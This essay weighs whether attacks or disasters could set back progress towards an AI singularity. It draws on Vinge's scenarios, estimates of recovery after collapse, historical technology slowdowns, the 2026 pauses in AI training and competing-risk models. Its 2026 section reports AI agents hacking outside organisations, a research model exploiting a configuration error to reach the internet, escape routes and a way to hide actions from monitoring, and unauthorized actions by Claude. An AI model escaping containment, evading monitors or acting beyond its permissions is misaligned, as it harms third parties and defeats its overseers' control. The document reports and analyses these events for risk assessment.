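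Losing half of output erases 35 years of growth at 2% a year. But rebuilding is often faster than growth at the frontier, because the survivors can copy techniques they already know work instead of inventing them again. At 7% a year, they would regain the old level of output in about ten years. After about 14 and a half years, they would reach the level the economy would have had if it had kept growing at 2%.

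If computing power normally grew fivefold each year, destroying nine tenths of it would set it back by less than a year and a half. To set it back thirty years through destruction alone, an attacker would have to leave less than one part in 10²⁰ intact, which is far less than a single chip.

Computing power is still vulnerable, because its fivefold annual increase depends on factories, electricity and enormous investment, all of which the same disaster could damage. If computing power afterwards grew by only 10% a year, the same loss of nine tenths would take 24 years to make up. The delay therefore depends mostly on *D*, the length of the halt, and *g*, the growth rate after it. An attack that destroyed no computers but led to a thirty-year ban would delay AI far more than one that destroyed most of the world's data centres and left people free to build new ones.

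### Vinge's futures without a singularity

In the slides for his talk *What If the Singularity Does NOT Happen*, Vernor Vinge (2007) describes a scenario, the Age of Failed Dreams, in which growth in computing stops without any destruction. Programmers in this scenario never learn to write software that makes full use of better hardware, and large projects fail so completely that their owners abandon them. A bug in a fully automatic flight control system could send a dozen aircraft to the same place at the same moment, whereas human controllers occasionally let two collide.

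After enough of these failures, customers no longer want faster chips that nobody can properly use. Manufacturers improve chips more slowly, even though they haven't reached any physical limit. Research on new materials then stagnates, partly because it relied on each new generation of computers. By 2040, the singularity still hasn't happened, and the enthusiasts who expected it have grown old.

Although nobody misuses technology in this story, it describes in detail how a loss of demand could stop progress, and an attack or accident could start the same sequence by making customers and investors unwilling to pay for AI. Vinge called the story a plausible explanation of why a singularity might not happen, but he still considered a singularity the most likely non-catastrophic outcome for the near future. Failing software is a less plausible cause now than it was in 2007, since by Anthropic's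 own figures AI systems write most of the company's approved code. A collapse in demand would more likely come from fear, cost or disappointing profits.

Vinge then described three ways history might continue without a singularity. His slides refer to diagrams of population and technological power. The Long Now Foundation, which hosted the talk, explains these diagrams in words in its summary, *What If the Singularity Does NOT Happen?* (2007).

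In "A Return to MADness", environmental stress drives nations back to nuclear confrontation and the policy of mutually assured destruction. One "bad afternoon", they use the weapons. According to the summary, humanity falls back to the Stone Age and dwindles to extinction. Vinge was sceptical of some well-known predictions about nuclear winter, but he thought a return to nuclear confrontation was very plausible and, under environmental stress, could very plausibly end civilisation.

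This scenario shows a gap in the fourth step of the setback argument. Stopping technical progress prevents new dangers but leaves the existing ones in place. Alfano (2026), in *When Communication Enables Catastrophe*, estimates that while nuclear forces remain on high alert, the yearly risk of nuclear war destroying civilisation is roughly 0.1% to 2%. Over a fifty-year halt, a constant yearly risk in that range gives a cumulative risk of about 5% to 64%. Alfano describes the work as a structured scenario analysis, because the only evidence comes from one civilisation over eighty years. Even at the low figure, a halt wouldn't be entirely safe, and environmental stress or poverty could raise the risk.

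"The Golden Age" is Vinge's optimistic alternative. The population declines peacefully and stabilises at around three billion, everyone has a high standard of living, and better education and communication help people make wiser decisions. He also hoped for research into extending life, since people who expected to be alive in 500 years would have a personal reason to plan that far ahead. He saw some trends favouring this future, including the effects of the internet, but did not think it the most plausible of the three.

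In "The Wheel of Time", even the best planning eventually fails, civilisation falls or staggers, and people rebuild it, in a repeating cycle. Archaeologists and "software dumpster divers" become especially valuable because they can recover lost techniques. Vinge feared that this scenario was "much more plausible" than the Golden Age. The Foundation's summary reports that he thought it the most probable of the three scenarios, but his slides don't compare it with A Return to MADness.

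The Wheel of Time is the closest of these futures to a series of setbacks, though Vinge had in mind megadisasters rather than small attacks. He admitted that "we know almost nothing about such cycles", except that the worst could probably kill everyone. He wanted self-sufficient settlements in space, both to preserve the species and to give humanity more than one history to learn from. This would require the cost of reaching orbit to fall at least tenfold from the $5,000 to $10,000 per kilogram he gave for 2007. He conceded that cheap access to space comes very close to being a weapon of mass destruction, so his protection against setbacks would also give people more destructive power.

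### Whether a setback would be temporary

Sienicki and Sienicki point out that a society might remain damaged for centuries and still be able to recover, and that recovery need not restore the same institutions or technologies.

The longest record of recovery comes from prehistory. In *Frequent disturbances enhanced the resilience of past human populations*, Riris, Silva and colleagues (2024) used radiocarbon dates from 16 regions to estimate how human activity rose and fell over 30,000 years. The method assumes that larger populations leave more datable remains. They identified 154 downturns, periods in which activity fell significantly below its expected growth. The median downturn lasted 98 years. About 30% lasted 50 years or less, and 29 downturns lasted more than 500 years.

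These figures suggest that setbacks of decades or centuries are normal, but they don't measure how long a modern economy would take to recover. Riris and colleagues estimated population rather than tracking techniques, and they left out studies that reported no downturns. Radiocarbon dates would also probably miss a downturn that lasted only a decade. Many downturns ended before activity had returned to its earlier level, often because another one began. Activity was back to at least 90% of its starting level by the end of about 40% of the downturns.

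Across populations of farmers, herders and hunter-gatherers, those that had suffered frequent downturns resisted later ones better and recovered faster. This is a correlation, and nobody knows whether it applies to people who depend on power grids. If it does, small setbacks might prepare people for larger ones, but it would also be a reason to worry about a civilisation that has never had to recover from a global collapse.

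Recovering from a much deeper collapse could take thousands of years. In *How long until recovery after collapse*, part of a continuing literature review, Florian Jehn estimates that people reduced to hunting and gathering would need about 5,000 years (range 3,400 to 8,500) to regain an industrial civilisation. He allows about 2,000 years to establish farming, 2,500 to build complex pre-industrial societies and 500 to industrialise. The estimate assumes a suitable climate. He is much less sure that people would industrialise again at all, because earlier generations have used up most of the easily accessible coal and metals.

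Rodriguez, in a draft funded by the Forethought Foundation, gives a wider range. She guesses that if history ran again, the conditions for an industrial revolution would typically take about 10,000 years to appear, or 90,000 on pessimistic assumptions. Survivors would have advantages that the first farmers lacked, such as books, engines to take apart and scrap metal to reuse. She expects these to make recovery between 3 and 90 times as fast, so her best guess is that it would take 100 to 3,700 years, and her pessimistic guess is 1,000 to 33,000.

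Rodriguez uses these times to calculate a 97% to 99.99% chance that humanity would recover before a natural disaster wiped it out. The estimate is reassuring about asteroids and volcanoes, but it leaves out war, deliberately spread disease, and any other new attempt at self-destruction. She warns that parts of the draft are probably wrong, and she now thinks permanent stagnation is somewhat more likely than she did before, mainly because extreme climate change could make farming difficult for hundreds of thousands of years.

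These estimates suggest that only a narrow range of damage would set progress back by decades. Ordinary destruction might delay it by a few years, while a fall to pre-industrial life would take centuries to reverse even by Jehn's estimate. A setback of decades would require something in between, with industry badly damaged but much of the knowledge preserved. Jehn's example of fast development is China, where the share of workers in farming fell from about 80% to 25% in fifty years. China could learn from countries that had already industrialised. Survivors of a partial collapse might do the same if some countries remained intact, but nobody would have that help if every country collapsed. Rodriguez adds that recovery becomes much harder once it takes longer than a human lifetime, because everyone who had run the old systems would be dead by then.

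Blanco, Haqq-Misra and Profitiliotis (2026), in *Projections of Earth's Technosphere*, simulated collapse and recovery in ten imagined futures, each lasting a thousand years. In their model, a civilisation uses up its resources at a steady rate and collapses when it runs out or when a random disaster strikes. It then lies dormant for a set period and starts again with part of its original resources. In seven of the ten futures, civilisation collapsed in every run. The share of time it was active ranged from 38% to 100%.

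In the most interrupted future, civilisation begins with 600 units of resources and uses 2.5 a year, so it lasts 240 years before first collapsing. After each collapse it is dormant for 100 years and recovers only 60 units, enough for another 24 years of activity. By the end of the millennium it has been active for about 384 years, or 38% of the time. The pattern resembles Vinge's Wheel of Time, but the 100-year delay is an assumption. Blanco and colleagues acknowledge that they chose such values to explore different futures and did not take them from observation.

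The simulation can show which assumptions matter most. In most of the futures that collapsed, the share of time a civilisation was active depended mainly on how fast it used its resources and how much it got back after each collapse. The share of technology that survived had almost no effect because the model counts a civilisation as active whenever it has resources, however primitive its technology. The model therefore can't be used to estimate how long AI research or biotechnology would be delayed.

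Blanco and colleagues also suggest ways to shorten a setback. People could store seeds, as the Svalbard Global Seed Vault does with more than a million samples, and assemble "recovery kits" of essential knowledge. Later generations would have to know that the kits existed and be able to understand them, a problem engineers already face when designing warnings for nuclear waste sites. A kit that helped survivors grow food and generate electricity could prevent enormous suffering. By speeding up recovery, it would also hasten the technologies that the setback had delayed.

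## What accidents and attacks have done to technologies in the past

Several technologies have slowed down or died out after a disaster, but most of them were already in trouble. Judging whether a limited disaster could stop progress for decades requires knowing, for each case, how much harm the disaster did, what slowed down and for how long, and what else could explain the slowdown.

### Nuclear power

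On 28 March 1979, part of a reactor core melted at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. Little radiation escaped, and most later studies found no clear effect on the health of people nearby. On 26 April 1986, a reactor exploded at Chernobyl in Soviet Ukraine, and about thirty workers and firefighters died within months. The authorities eventually moved some 350,000 people. United Nations agencies later estimated that the radiation might kill up to 4,000 of those most exposed, though other estimates are several times higher.

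The slowdown that followed in the United States was long enough for the setback argument. The first reactors that American utilities ordered after 1978 and went on to finish were the two at Vogtle in Georgia, which began operating in 2023 and 2024.

But the decline began before the accident at Three Mile Island. Utilities eventually cancelled every reactor they had ordered between 1974 and 1978. Demand for electricity was growing more slowly after the oil crisis of 1973, and high interest rates made it very expensive to borrow for a plant that took a decade to build. *Historical construction costs of global nuclear power reactors* (Lovering, Yip and Nordhaus, 2016) found that costs had roughly tripled among American reactors begun between 1967 and 1972 and finished before the accident. Worldwide, the number of reactors on which construction began peaked in 1976. The accident made the decline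 worse, because regulators issued no new operating licences for about a year and demanded changes to half-built plants. It probably helped turn the decline into a halt.

The halt also applied only to new orders. American nuclear plants more than doubled their output during the 1980s, as utilities finished reactors they had already started. France, which had little oil or gas of its own, kept building through both accidents and by 1990 got about three quarters of its electricity from nuclear power. Italians voted against nuclear power in 1987, and Italy had closed its last plants by 1990. The two neighbours' opposite responses to Chernobyl suggest that its effect depended heavily on what each country could use instead of nuclear power.

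### Gene therapy

Gene therapy treats disease by putting new genetic material into a patient's cells, often with a modified virus. Jesse Gelsinger, an 18-year-old with a rare liver disorder, died in September 1999, four days after researchers at the University of Pennsylvania injected him with such a virus. Investigators found that the team should have excluded him from the trial because his blood contained too much ammonia, and that his consent form did not mention monkeys that had died after similar treatment.

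The US Food and Drug Administration stopped the university's gene therapy trials, and many investors lost interest in the field. Europe did not approve a gene therapy until 2012, and the United States did not approve one for an inherited disease until 2017.

The death more plausibly delayed gene therapy by a few years than by all eighteen, though nobody can measure the delay. No gene therapy was close to approval in 1999, and advisers to the US National Institutes of Health had warned four years earlier that researchers were overselling their results. From 2002, several children in a French trial developed leukaemia because the virus used to treat them had inserted the therapeutic gene near a gene that can cause cancer. Researchers needed better viruses, which would have taken years to find even without the death. James Wilson, who had led the institute behind the Pennsylvania trial, went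 on to discover some of them. China approved a gene therapy for cancer in 2003.

### Passenger airships

The German airship Hindenburg caught fire while landing in New Jersey on 6 May 1937, in front of newsreel cameras. Thirty-six people died. Regular long-distance passenger flights by airship ended and have not resumed.

This slowdown is the longest and the easiest to explain without the disaster. Britain had already given up on airships after its R101 crashed in 1930 and killed 48 people, and the US Navy had lost 73 men when the Akron crashed in 1933. By 1937 only Germany still ran passenger airships. It filled them with flammable hydrogen because the United States controlled nearly all of the world's helium. After Germany annexed Austria in 1938, the Americans refused to sell it any.

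Aeroplanes would soon have taken the airships' passengers anyway. Pan American was already flying people across the Pacific in 1936 and began carrying them across the Atlantic in 1939, at about twice the speed of an airship. The fire probably ended the airship business a few years early, but it did not slow progress in flight as a whole.

### The American pause on virus research

In 2014, staff at the US Centers for Disease Control may have inhaled live anthrax after a laboratory failed to kill its samples. The same year, someone found forgotten vials of smallpox in a government storeroom. Nobody fell ill. That October, the White House suspended federal funding for experiments that could be expected to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous or contagious in mammals. The pause lasted until December 2017, when officials introduced a new system for reviewing such work.

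Scientists had been arguing about these experiments since 2011, when two teams announced that they had made bird flu spread through the air between ferrets. Influenza researchers had voluntarily paused the experiments for a year in 2012. The laboratory mistakes gave the critics a new chance to press their case.

The pause shows that a government can halt dangerous research before anyone dies. But it was very narrow, affecting about twenty projects at first, many of which soon received exemptions, and it did not bind other countries or private funders. It also did not settle the matter, and in May 2025 another presidential order suspended funding for dangerous experiments of this kind while officials wrote a new policy.

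### Technologies that harm did not slow

Two jumbo jets collided on a runway in Tenerife in 1977, killing 583 people, more than any other aviation accident. Airlines changed how crews and controllers talk to each other, and passenger numbers kept rising. Accidents have hurt individual designs much more than aviation as a whole. After two Comets, the first jet airliners, broke up in the air in 1954, the type did not carry passengers again for four years, and Boeing took most of the market. Regulators in the United States grounded the Boeing 737 MAX for twenty months after two crashes killed 346 people, and airlines flew other aeroplanes instead. Even the attacks of 11 September 2001, which killed nearly 3,000 people, set American air travel back by only about three years, and a recession that had already begun may explain part of that setback.

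The anthrax letters of 2001 killed five people and led to a boom in research on the agents the attacker had used. American spending on civilian biodefence rose from under $1 billion in 2001 to about $4 billion the next year, and the number of laboratories equipped for the most dangerous pathogens roughly tripled by 2009, counting planned ones. New background checks and security rules slowed individual projects. But if the FBI was right that the attacker worked in biodefence, the government responded by training many more people with the same access, so its effort to defend against attacks may have raised what Sotos calls E.

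By the end of 1945, the atomic bombs dropped on Hiroshima and Nagasaki had killed between 110,000 and 210,000 people. An American plan to put atomic energy under international control failed the following year. The United States had about 300 nuclear weapons by 1950 and more than 18,000 by 1960, and the Soviet Union had built its own. The Cold War explains most of this growth, but the bombings had also shown every government what the weapon could do.

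### What separates the two groups

The amount of harm doesn't explain why some technologies were held back after an accident or attack and others advanced faster. The pause in virus research followed no deaths and gene therapy's troubles followed one, while the atomic bombs that killed more than 100,000 people were followed by an arms race. The table compares the cases on four features that might explain the difference.

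| Technology | Substitute | Military value | Countries involved | Whose consent it needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| American nuclear power | Coal and gas | Low | Many, and some kept building | Regulators, investors, local residents |
| Gene therapy | Other treatments, for some diseases | Low | Several | Regulators, patients |
| Passenger airships | Aeroplanes | Low by 1937 | Only Germany by 1937 | Passengers |
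| Virus-enhancing experiments | Other ways to study viruses | Some, for biodefence | Several | The government that paid |
| Aviation | None as fast over long distances | High | Nearly all | Regulators, passengers |
| Biodefence research | None | High | Several | Governments |
| Nuclear weapons | None | Very high | One, then more | Governments, largely in secret |

Substitutes and military value best distinguish the technologies people gave up from the ones they kept. People gave up a technology most readily when they could get nearly the same thing another way, and governments kept the ones they thought they needed for defence. Public consent also mattered, but mainly when there were substitutes. Airline passengers could have refused to fly after the Tenerife crash, but most kept flying because the alternative was a week at sea or no journey.

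The number of countries using a technology affects how complete a halt is. Only the passenger airship disappeared everywhere, and by then just one country was still flying it. Nuclear power and gene therapy continued in other countries.

These seven cases are all famous and their features overlap, so they can't show how much each feature matters. The setback argument is about misuse, but all the slowdowns followed accidents. The deliberate attacks led to more biodefence research and more nuclear weapons, and air travel recovered fairly quickly. Poison gas fits this pattern. It killed about 90,000 soldiers in the First World War, and in 1925 governments agreed not to use it in war. Several of them went on developing it, though, and German chemists discovered the first nerve agents in the 1930s.

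This may be because an accident suggests that a technology doesn't work as promised, whereas an attack shows that it works and that an enemy might have it. A government that has just been attacked will probably restrict private access to the technology and increase its own research. That could make further misuse harder, but it would not cause a decades-long halt in progress.

### The pauses in AI development in 2026

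AI companies paused some of their work in 2026 after their agents attacked outside organisations. OpenAI acted first, right after the attack on Hugging Face. It stopped running its most advanced models in research clusters wherever they could execute code or reach the internet, then let individual projects resume under tighter controls. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, disclosed a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on the latest models the company meant to release. Reinforcement learning is the stage at which developers reward a model for doing tasks well. The largest planned run of this kind and many projects involving Astra, the company's next model, stayed on hold, but smaller training runs and tests continued. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the largest run restarted on 28 August.

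A second pause followed within a month. The Hans India's *OpenAI resumes AI training without live internet* dates it to 20 September, when OpenAI discovered that a research model had used a configuration error to get limited internet access. This time the company stopped training and evaluating its most capable models. It resumed reinforcement learning and internal use of these models on 1 October, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*.

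OpenAI resumed training under different conditions. Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* describes an "offline world" of stored web pages where agents can practise browsing without touching live sites. OpenAI had used teams of agents to attack its defences, and they found several ways out, which it says it has closed. In October, METR and Redwood Research reported further weaknesses from a review earlier in the year, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had fixed all the weaknesses affecting its production safeguards, but The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) notes that the two organisations had not verified this.

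OpenAI also halted the release of GPT-6.1 Astra on 28 September after its own researchers raised safety concerns, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), dated 18 November, still gives it as an example of a model the company is holding back.

Anthropic's first pause was narrower, suspending some cybersecurity tests and its riskier reinforcement learning environments for several weeks, according to the company's account of 31 August. *Anthropic follows OpenAI in pausing some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) links the halt to unauthorised actions by agents on the internet. The pause was awkward for the company. *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (Mills and Sabin, 2026) points out that Anthropic had previously said it wouldn't need to pause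 if its safety guardrails were followed.

If Anthropic's account is right, no incident caused the longest delay. On 30 November its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had put off pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the first and most expensive stage of building a model. He wanted time to protect the model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) from theft and to improve its alignment, meaning how reliably it does what people intend. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that he will extend the delay if he isn't satisfied by January. Before its stock market launch, Anthropic had disclosed a delay that NDTV's *Anthropic Halts AI Training Over Security Concerns Ahead Of IPO* puts at more than a month, and this is probably the same one.

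Even this delay is partial, because smaller research projects are continuing and will make up some of the lost time, as Amodei acknowledges according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026). One reader commenting on StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, asked whether Anthropic might simply have finished pretraining one set of models and moved on to the next stage, as it would have done anyway. Outsiders can't rule that out, but Anthropic is also moving more than 100 additional technical employees to safety work, which is harder to explain as routine.

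### What the pauses can show

None of these pauses tests the setback argument directly, because most were responses to what agents did without instructions. Entrepreneur's *Anthropic CEO Says the Company Is Holding Back New AI Models* reports the closest thing to a response to misuse. Anthropic postponed some launches as a precaution because its safeguards might not prevent misuse, but no attack had forced it to do so.

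The Hugging Face attack also did little harm. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, concedes that nobody was hurt and that the economic damage was minimal. He worries that within 6 to 12 months a more capable group of agents might take over a large share of the internet's computers and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. How companies behaved after a nearly harmless incident is weak evidence of what governments would do after an attack on that scale.

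The pauses show that competing companies can stop some training voluntarily, which Vinge and Chalmers gave reasons to doubt, but such pauses tend to be short. A thirty-year setback is 260 times as long as a six-week pause. In November, METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. If all of that progress stopped for six weeks every year, the average pace would still be about 1.8 times that of a year earlier.

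Growth may stay slower even after the halts end. OpenAI says its new monitoring takes about a fifth as much computing power as running the models it monitors, and that stricter requirements slow its releases. Anthropic plans to try waiting 14 days before it uses a new frontier model to develop a more powerful one, and Amodei has proposed a law that would extend the wait to between 60 and 90 days. Such a law would set a minimum for what Ord calls the generation time. This minimum would rule out the most explosive scenarios but still allow very fast progress.

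In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", because of its benefits and because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. He says American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. Amodei has a stake in this view, since his company would lose a great deal from a long halt, but von Neumann gave much the same reason without having such a company to protect.

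### Whether one disaster could end public support for AI

Michael Wooldridge, a computer scientist at Oxford, told the Guardian in February 2026 that AI could suffer its own Hindenburg disaster. His main reason was that commercial pressure pushes companies to release products before testing them properly. He also argued that AI is now in so many systems that the failure could happen almost anywhere. His examples included a faulty update to self-driving cars and an AI-assisted attack that grounds the world's airlines.

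Stuart Russell has described a conversation in which the head of an AI company, whom he did not name, told him that governments would regulate AI seriously only after a disaster on the scale of Chernobyl. The remark suggests that some people in the industry expect one event to change the politics of AI.

Wooldridge is right about the pressure, but the Hindenburg is a poor guide to what would follow. Airship passengers could switch to aeroplanes. Someone who stopped trusting one company's AI would be more likely to switch to another company's than to give up AI, just as airlines switched from the Comet to the Boeing 707. Armed forces also have reasons to want AI, and more than one country can build it. In these respects, AI looks more like aeroplanes than airships.

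Nuclear power is the more worrying precedent for AI companies, because they too need investors, electricity and large sites that local people can oppose. So far investors have not been deterred. Between July and September 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google all admitted that their models had broken into other organisations' systems. In November, Anthropic raised $81 billion in the largest stock market launch on record, and its shares rose 15.9% on the day it announced the training delay. One day's trading is weak evidence, though, and the public may react differently from investors. Investors also had no deaths to consider, and a disaster that killed thousands could turn both them and the public against AI. To stop progress for decades, however, it would have to create opposition in both China and the United States that lasted even after competition resumed.

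## Which outcome would come first

Whichever of a singularity, self-destruction or a setback happens first will change the chances of the other two. Statisticians call such outcomes competing risks. For example, someone who dies of a heart attack can no longer die of cancer.

### Three clocks

Suppose that every year carries a 5% chance of a singularity, a 0.5% chance of self-destruction and a 1% chance of a setback. All three hazard rates are invented. If they stay constant and the events are independent, each event's chance of coming first is its share of the total rate of 6.5%:

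- singularity: 5 / 6.5 = 77%
- self-destruction: 0.5 / 6.5 = 8%
- setback: 1 / 6.5 = 15%

The first event arrives after about 15 years on average. The 77% includes takeovers as well as happier results.

The simplest assumption about a setback is that it stops the other two clocks for a while and later restarts them unchanged. The civilisation then faces the same odds as before, including the same 15% chance that another setback comes next. Adding up all the rounds, the chance that a singularity comes before self-destruction is

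0.769 × (1 + 0.154 + 0.154² + …) = 0.769 / 0.846 = 91%,

which leaves 9% for self-destruction. This is the same as 5 / 5.5, the answer for a world in which setbacks never happen. They only delay the result. With these rates there are 0.18 setbacks on average before one of the other events, so if each lasts thirty years, the average wait grows from about 18 years to about 24.

A setback changes the final probabilities of self-destruction and the singularity only if it changes the ratio between their rates, leaves only one of them possible while it lasts, or never ends. The table gives an example of each.

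| What a setback does | Singularity | Self-destruction | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stops both clocks, then restarts them unchanged | 90.9% | 9.1% | 0% |
| Halves the later rate of self-destruction | 91.6% | 8.4% | 0% |
| Halves the later rate of a singularity | 89.7% | 10.3% | 0% |
| Stops AI for 30 years but leaves the danger of self-destruction | 88.7% | 11.3% | 0% |
| Stops both clocks, but one setback in ten never ends | 89.3% | 8.9% | 1.8% |

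Being cautious only about AI can therefore backfire, because it leaves more time for a war. But none of these changes is large, because a setback comes first only 15% of the time. If the chance of a setback were 10% per year instead of 1%, the chance of self-destruction in the fourth row would be 27%.

The results depend far more on the invented rates than on what a setback does. If the yearly chance of a singularity were 0.5% instead of 5%, singularity and self-destruction would be equally likely in the end. Constant rates are also doubtful, since the danger from individuals may grow as technology spreads, and a singularity may be impossible until AI reaches some level of ability. If a singularity were impossible for the next twenty years and had a 5% yearly chance after that, its chance of coming first would fall from 77% to 57%, while a setback would have a 29% chance and self-destruction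 14%.

### What forecasters have guessed

Nobody has measured these rates, but some people have estimated related risks. In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe within a century at one in six, and considered AI the largest source of risk. In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute held a tournament in which specialists and "superforecasters", people with excellent records of predicting short-range events, estimated the chance of human extinction by 2100.

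| Estimate | AI | Engineered pandemic | Nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ord, existential catastrophe within a century | 10% | 3.3% | 0.1% |
| Specialists, extinction by 2100 | 3% | 1% | 0.55% |
| Superforecasters, extinction by 2100 | 0.38% | 0.01% | 0.074% |

The figures for AI differ by a factor of 26, so they are a poor guide to how large the danger is. The ranking is more consistent, since in each row the risk from AI is between about two and five times the risk from engineered pandemics and nuclear war combined. But Ord and the people in the tournament had read many of the same arguments, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks.

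The ranking also depends on how bad the event has to be. Participants in the tournament separately estimated the risk of catastrophes that kill at least a tenth of humanity within five years. The superforecasters gave nuclear war a 4% chance of causing one by 2100 and AI about 2%, while the specialists still ranked AI higher, at 12% compared with 8% for nuclear war. Someone who thinks AI is more likely to cause extinction can still expect a nuclear war to come first.

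All of these numbers predate the AI systems of the past three years, and newer estimates rarely cover all three dangers together. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) covers only AI. Just over half of the researchers surveyed gave at least a 10% chance that people's inability to control AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power.

In 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute asked specialists how likely people were to cause an epidemic, deliberately or by accident, that killed more than 100,000. The median answer was 0.3% per year, rising to 1.5% if AI could match a top team of virologists at solving laboratory problems, which one model had apparently already done. The specialists thought that safeguards on AI models and screening of DNA orders could bring the risk back down to about 0.4%. An epidemic of that size would fall far short of self-destruction,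 but the answers suggest that progress towards a singularity could make misuse several times as likely, so the timing of the two outcomes may be linked.

### When one clock speeds up another

MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) argue in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* that AI able to replace human researchers would probably fit a century of technological progress into less than a decade. To illustrate this, they imagine the twentieth century happening ten times as fast. The Manhattan Project begins in October 1926, and the first bomb falls on Hiroshima three months later. The Cuban missile crisis lasts 31 hours, and President Kennedy has 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet ultimatum. His brother Robert, who took part in the real negotiations, believed that even a 24-hour limit would have led to a much riskier decision.

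The replay understates the danger in one respect, because it speeds up people as well. In reality, people would think no faster than they do now, and parliaments and regulators would work no faster either. Some inventions could also make war more attractive. An effective missile defence might let a nuclear power strike first without fear of retaliation, and its rivals might attack before it was finished. MacAskill and Moorhouse also imagine swarms of insect-sized drones, and calculate that one for every person on Earth would fit inside a large aircraft hangar. They think rapid progress would significantly raise the yearly risk of a global catastrophe for many years.

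The same progress would produce defences, such as ultraviolet lamps that kill germs in the air. Many people who expect superintelligence therefore hope to leave most other problems to it, once its developers have made it safe. MacAskill and Moorhouse object that some dangers will arrive before AI can help with them, and that some remedies take years even with the best advice. Their examples include destructive weapons and attempts by people to seize power using AI. They expect such attempts to become feasible before a takeover by machines, because AI systems could seize power more easily with the help of people who already have some.

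How much this matters depends on whether acceleration shortens the gap between a weapon and its defence. Suppose a defence normally takes ten years of research and two years to manufacture and distribute. If research goes ten times as fast but manufacturing and distribution don't speed up, the gap shrinks from twelve years to three. But new weapons also appear ten times as often, so at any moment two and a half times as many weapons lack a defence. The yearly risk rises by that factor, while the total risk from each weapon falls to a quarter. Acceleration could therefore make the coming decade more dangerous but the whole series of inventions safer. The calculation assumes that people protect themselves just as competently when they have to hurry, which Robert Kennedy's remark gives some reason to doubt.

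A race to build superintelligence could also cause a war before anyone succeeds. A country that saw its rival about to gain an overwhelming military advantage would have a reason to attack while it still could, and the leader might strike first for fear of being overtaken. If the race raised the yearly risk of a war that destroyed civilisation from 0.5% to 2% in its last five years, the total risk over those years would rise from about 2.5% to 9.6%.

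In *MADness*, Vinge (2013) multiplied each danger's likelihood by its destructiveness and ranked war between great powers highest. He worried less about the few people who want to destroy things than about the hundreds of thousands of talented people who design weapons for rich states. These weapons also rely on automated systems that act faster than people can respond. He thought great-power war would remain the leading danger as long as everyone lived within reach of the weapons, so surviving that danger had to come before any better future.

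MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that the United States and China could make a race less dangerous by agreeing in advance that the winner would share the benefits and respect the loser's sovereignty. As long as nobody knows who will win, both might prefer a guaranteed fifth of the resulting wealth and power to a one-in-five chance of having all of it. Once one side was clearly ahead, it would have much less reason to sign. The agreement would also be hard to enforce, because the winner might be powerful enough to ignore its promises.

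If people kept control of the superintelligence, it might greatly reduce the danger of misuse afterwards, for example by detecting new diseases within days or checking that states were keeping their treaties. A yearly self-destruction risk of 0.5% adds up to 39% over a century, while a yearly risk of 0.01% adds up to 1%. A singularity could raise the risk of self-destruction as it approached and lower it after it arrived, so its timing affects the total risk in two opposite ways.

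### Dangerous periods and dangerous steps

In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom distinguished state risks from step risks, which Ord calls transition risks. A state risk comes from being in a certain situation and accumulates for as long as the situation lasts. For example, as long as nobody can deflect asteroids, the cumulative chance that a large one hits the Earth grows every year. A transition risk arises only when people move to a new situation, such as by switching on the first superintelligent machine.

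If most of the danger is state risk, which builds up the longer people stay in a dangerous situation, they should leave that situation quickly. If most of it comes from a single step, they should prepare for as long as preparation helps. According to *Superintelligence 27*, the notes of a reading group on Bostrom's book, Bostrom thought the state risks of a world without advanced AI were low compared with the risk of the transition to advanced AI. This was a large part of why he didn't want computer hardware to improve quickly.

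Nuclear arsenals are mostly a state risk, because they could destroy civilisation in any year that they exist. Sotos's dangerous individuals are also a state risk, which grows with their number. Creating a superintelligence looks more like a transition, although a gradual loss of control would have no single moment at which people could hesitate. Setbacks prolong exposure to the state risks and postpone the transition.

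### Two models of growth and danger

Economists have built both ideas into models of growth. Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, asks how much existential risk people should accept for the wealth that AI could bring. He assumes that AI raises consumption by *g* = 10% a year but carries a yearly chance *δ* of killing everyone, and that a world which stops using it faces no such risk. Let *v* be the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. Using AI for longer is worthwhile as long as

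*g* > *δv*,

which means that the extra growth is worth more than the expected loss of life. In the United States, a year of life is worth about $250,000 and average consumption is about $40,000, so *v* is about 6. If *δ* is 1%, people should use AI until they are so rich that *v* reaches 10. If *δ* is 2%, the limit is 5, which they have already passed, so they should not use it at all. Jones calls both values of *δ* "completely made up".

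How long it takes *v* to rise from 6 to 10 depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value. If well-being rises with the logarithm of consumption, people should run the AI for 40 years, accepting a one-in-three chance of extinction to become 55 times as rich. But if well-being has an upper limit, as many economists assume, they should accept much less risk. In one standard version, they stop after four and a half years, having become 57% richer and run a 4% risk of extinction.

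In the same version, people should accept a single, immediate risk of at most 4.9% in exchange for growth of 10% a year, and only 7.1% for a singularity that makes everyone infinitely rich. If AI also halved the death rate, the acceptable risk would rise to about 30% in both cases. Extra money matters less and less as people get richer, but a longer life directly offsets the chance of an early death.

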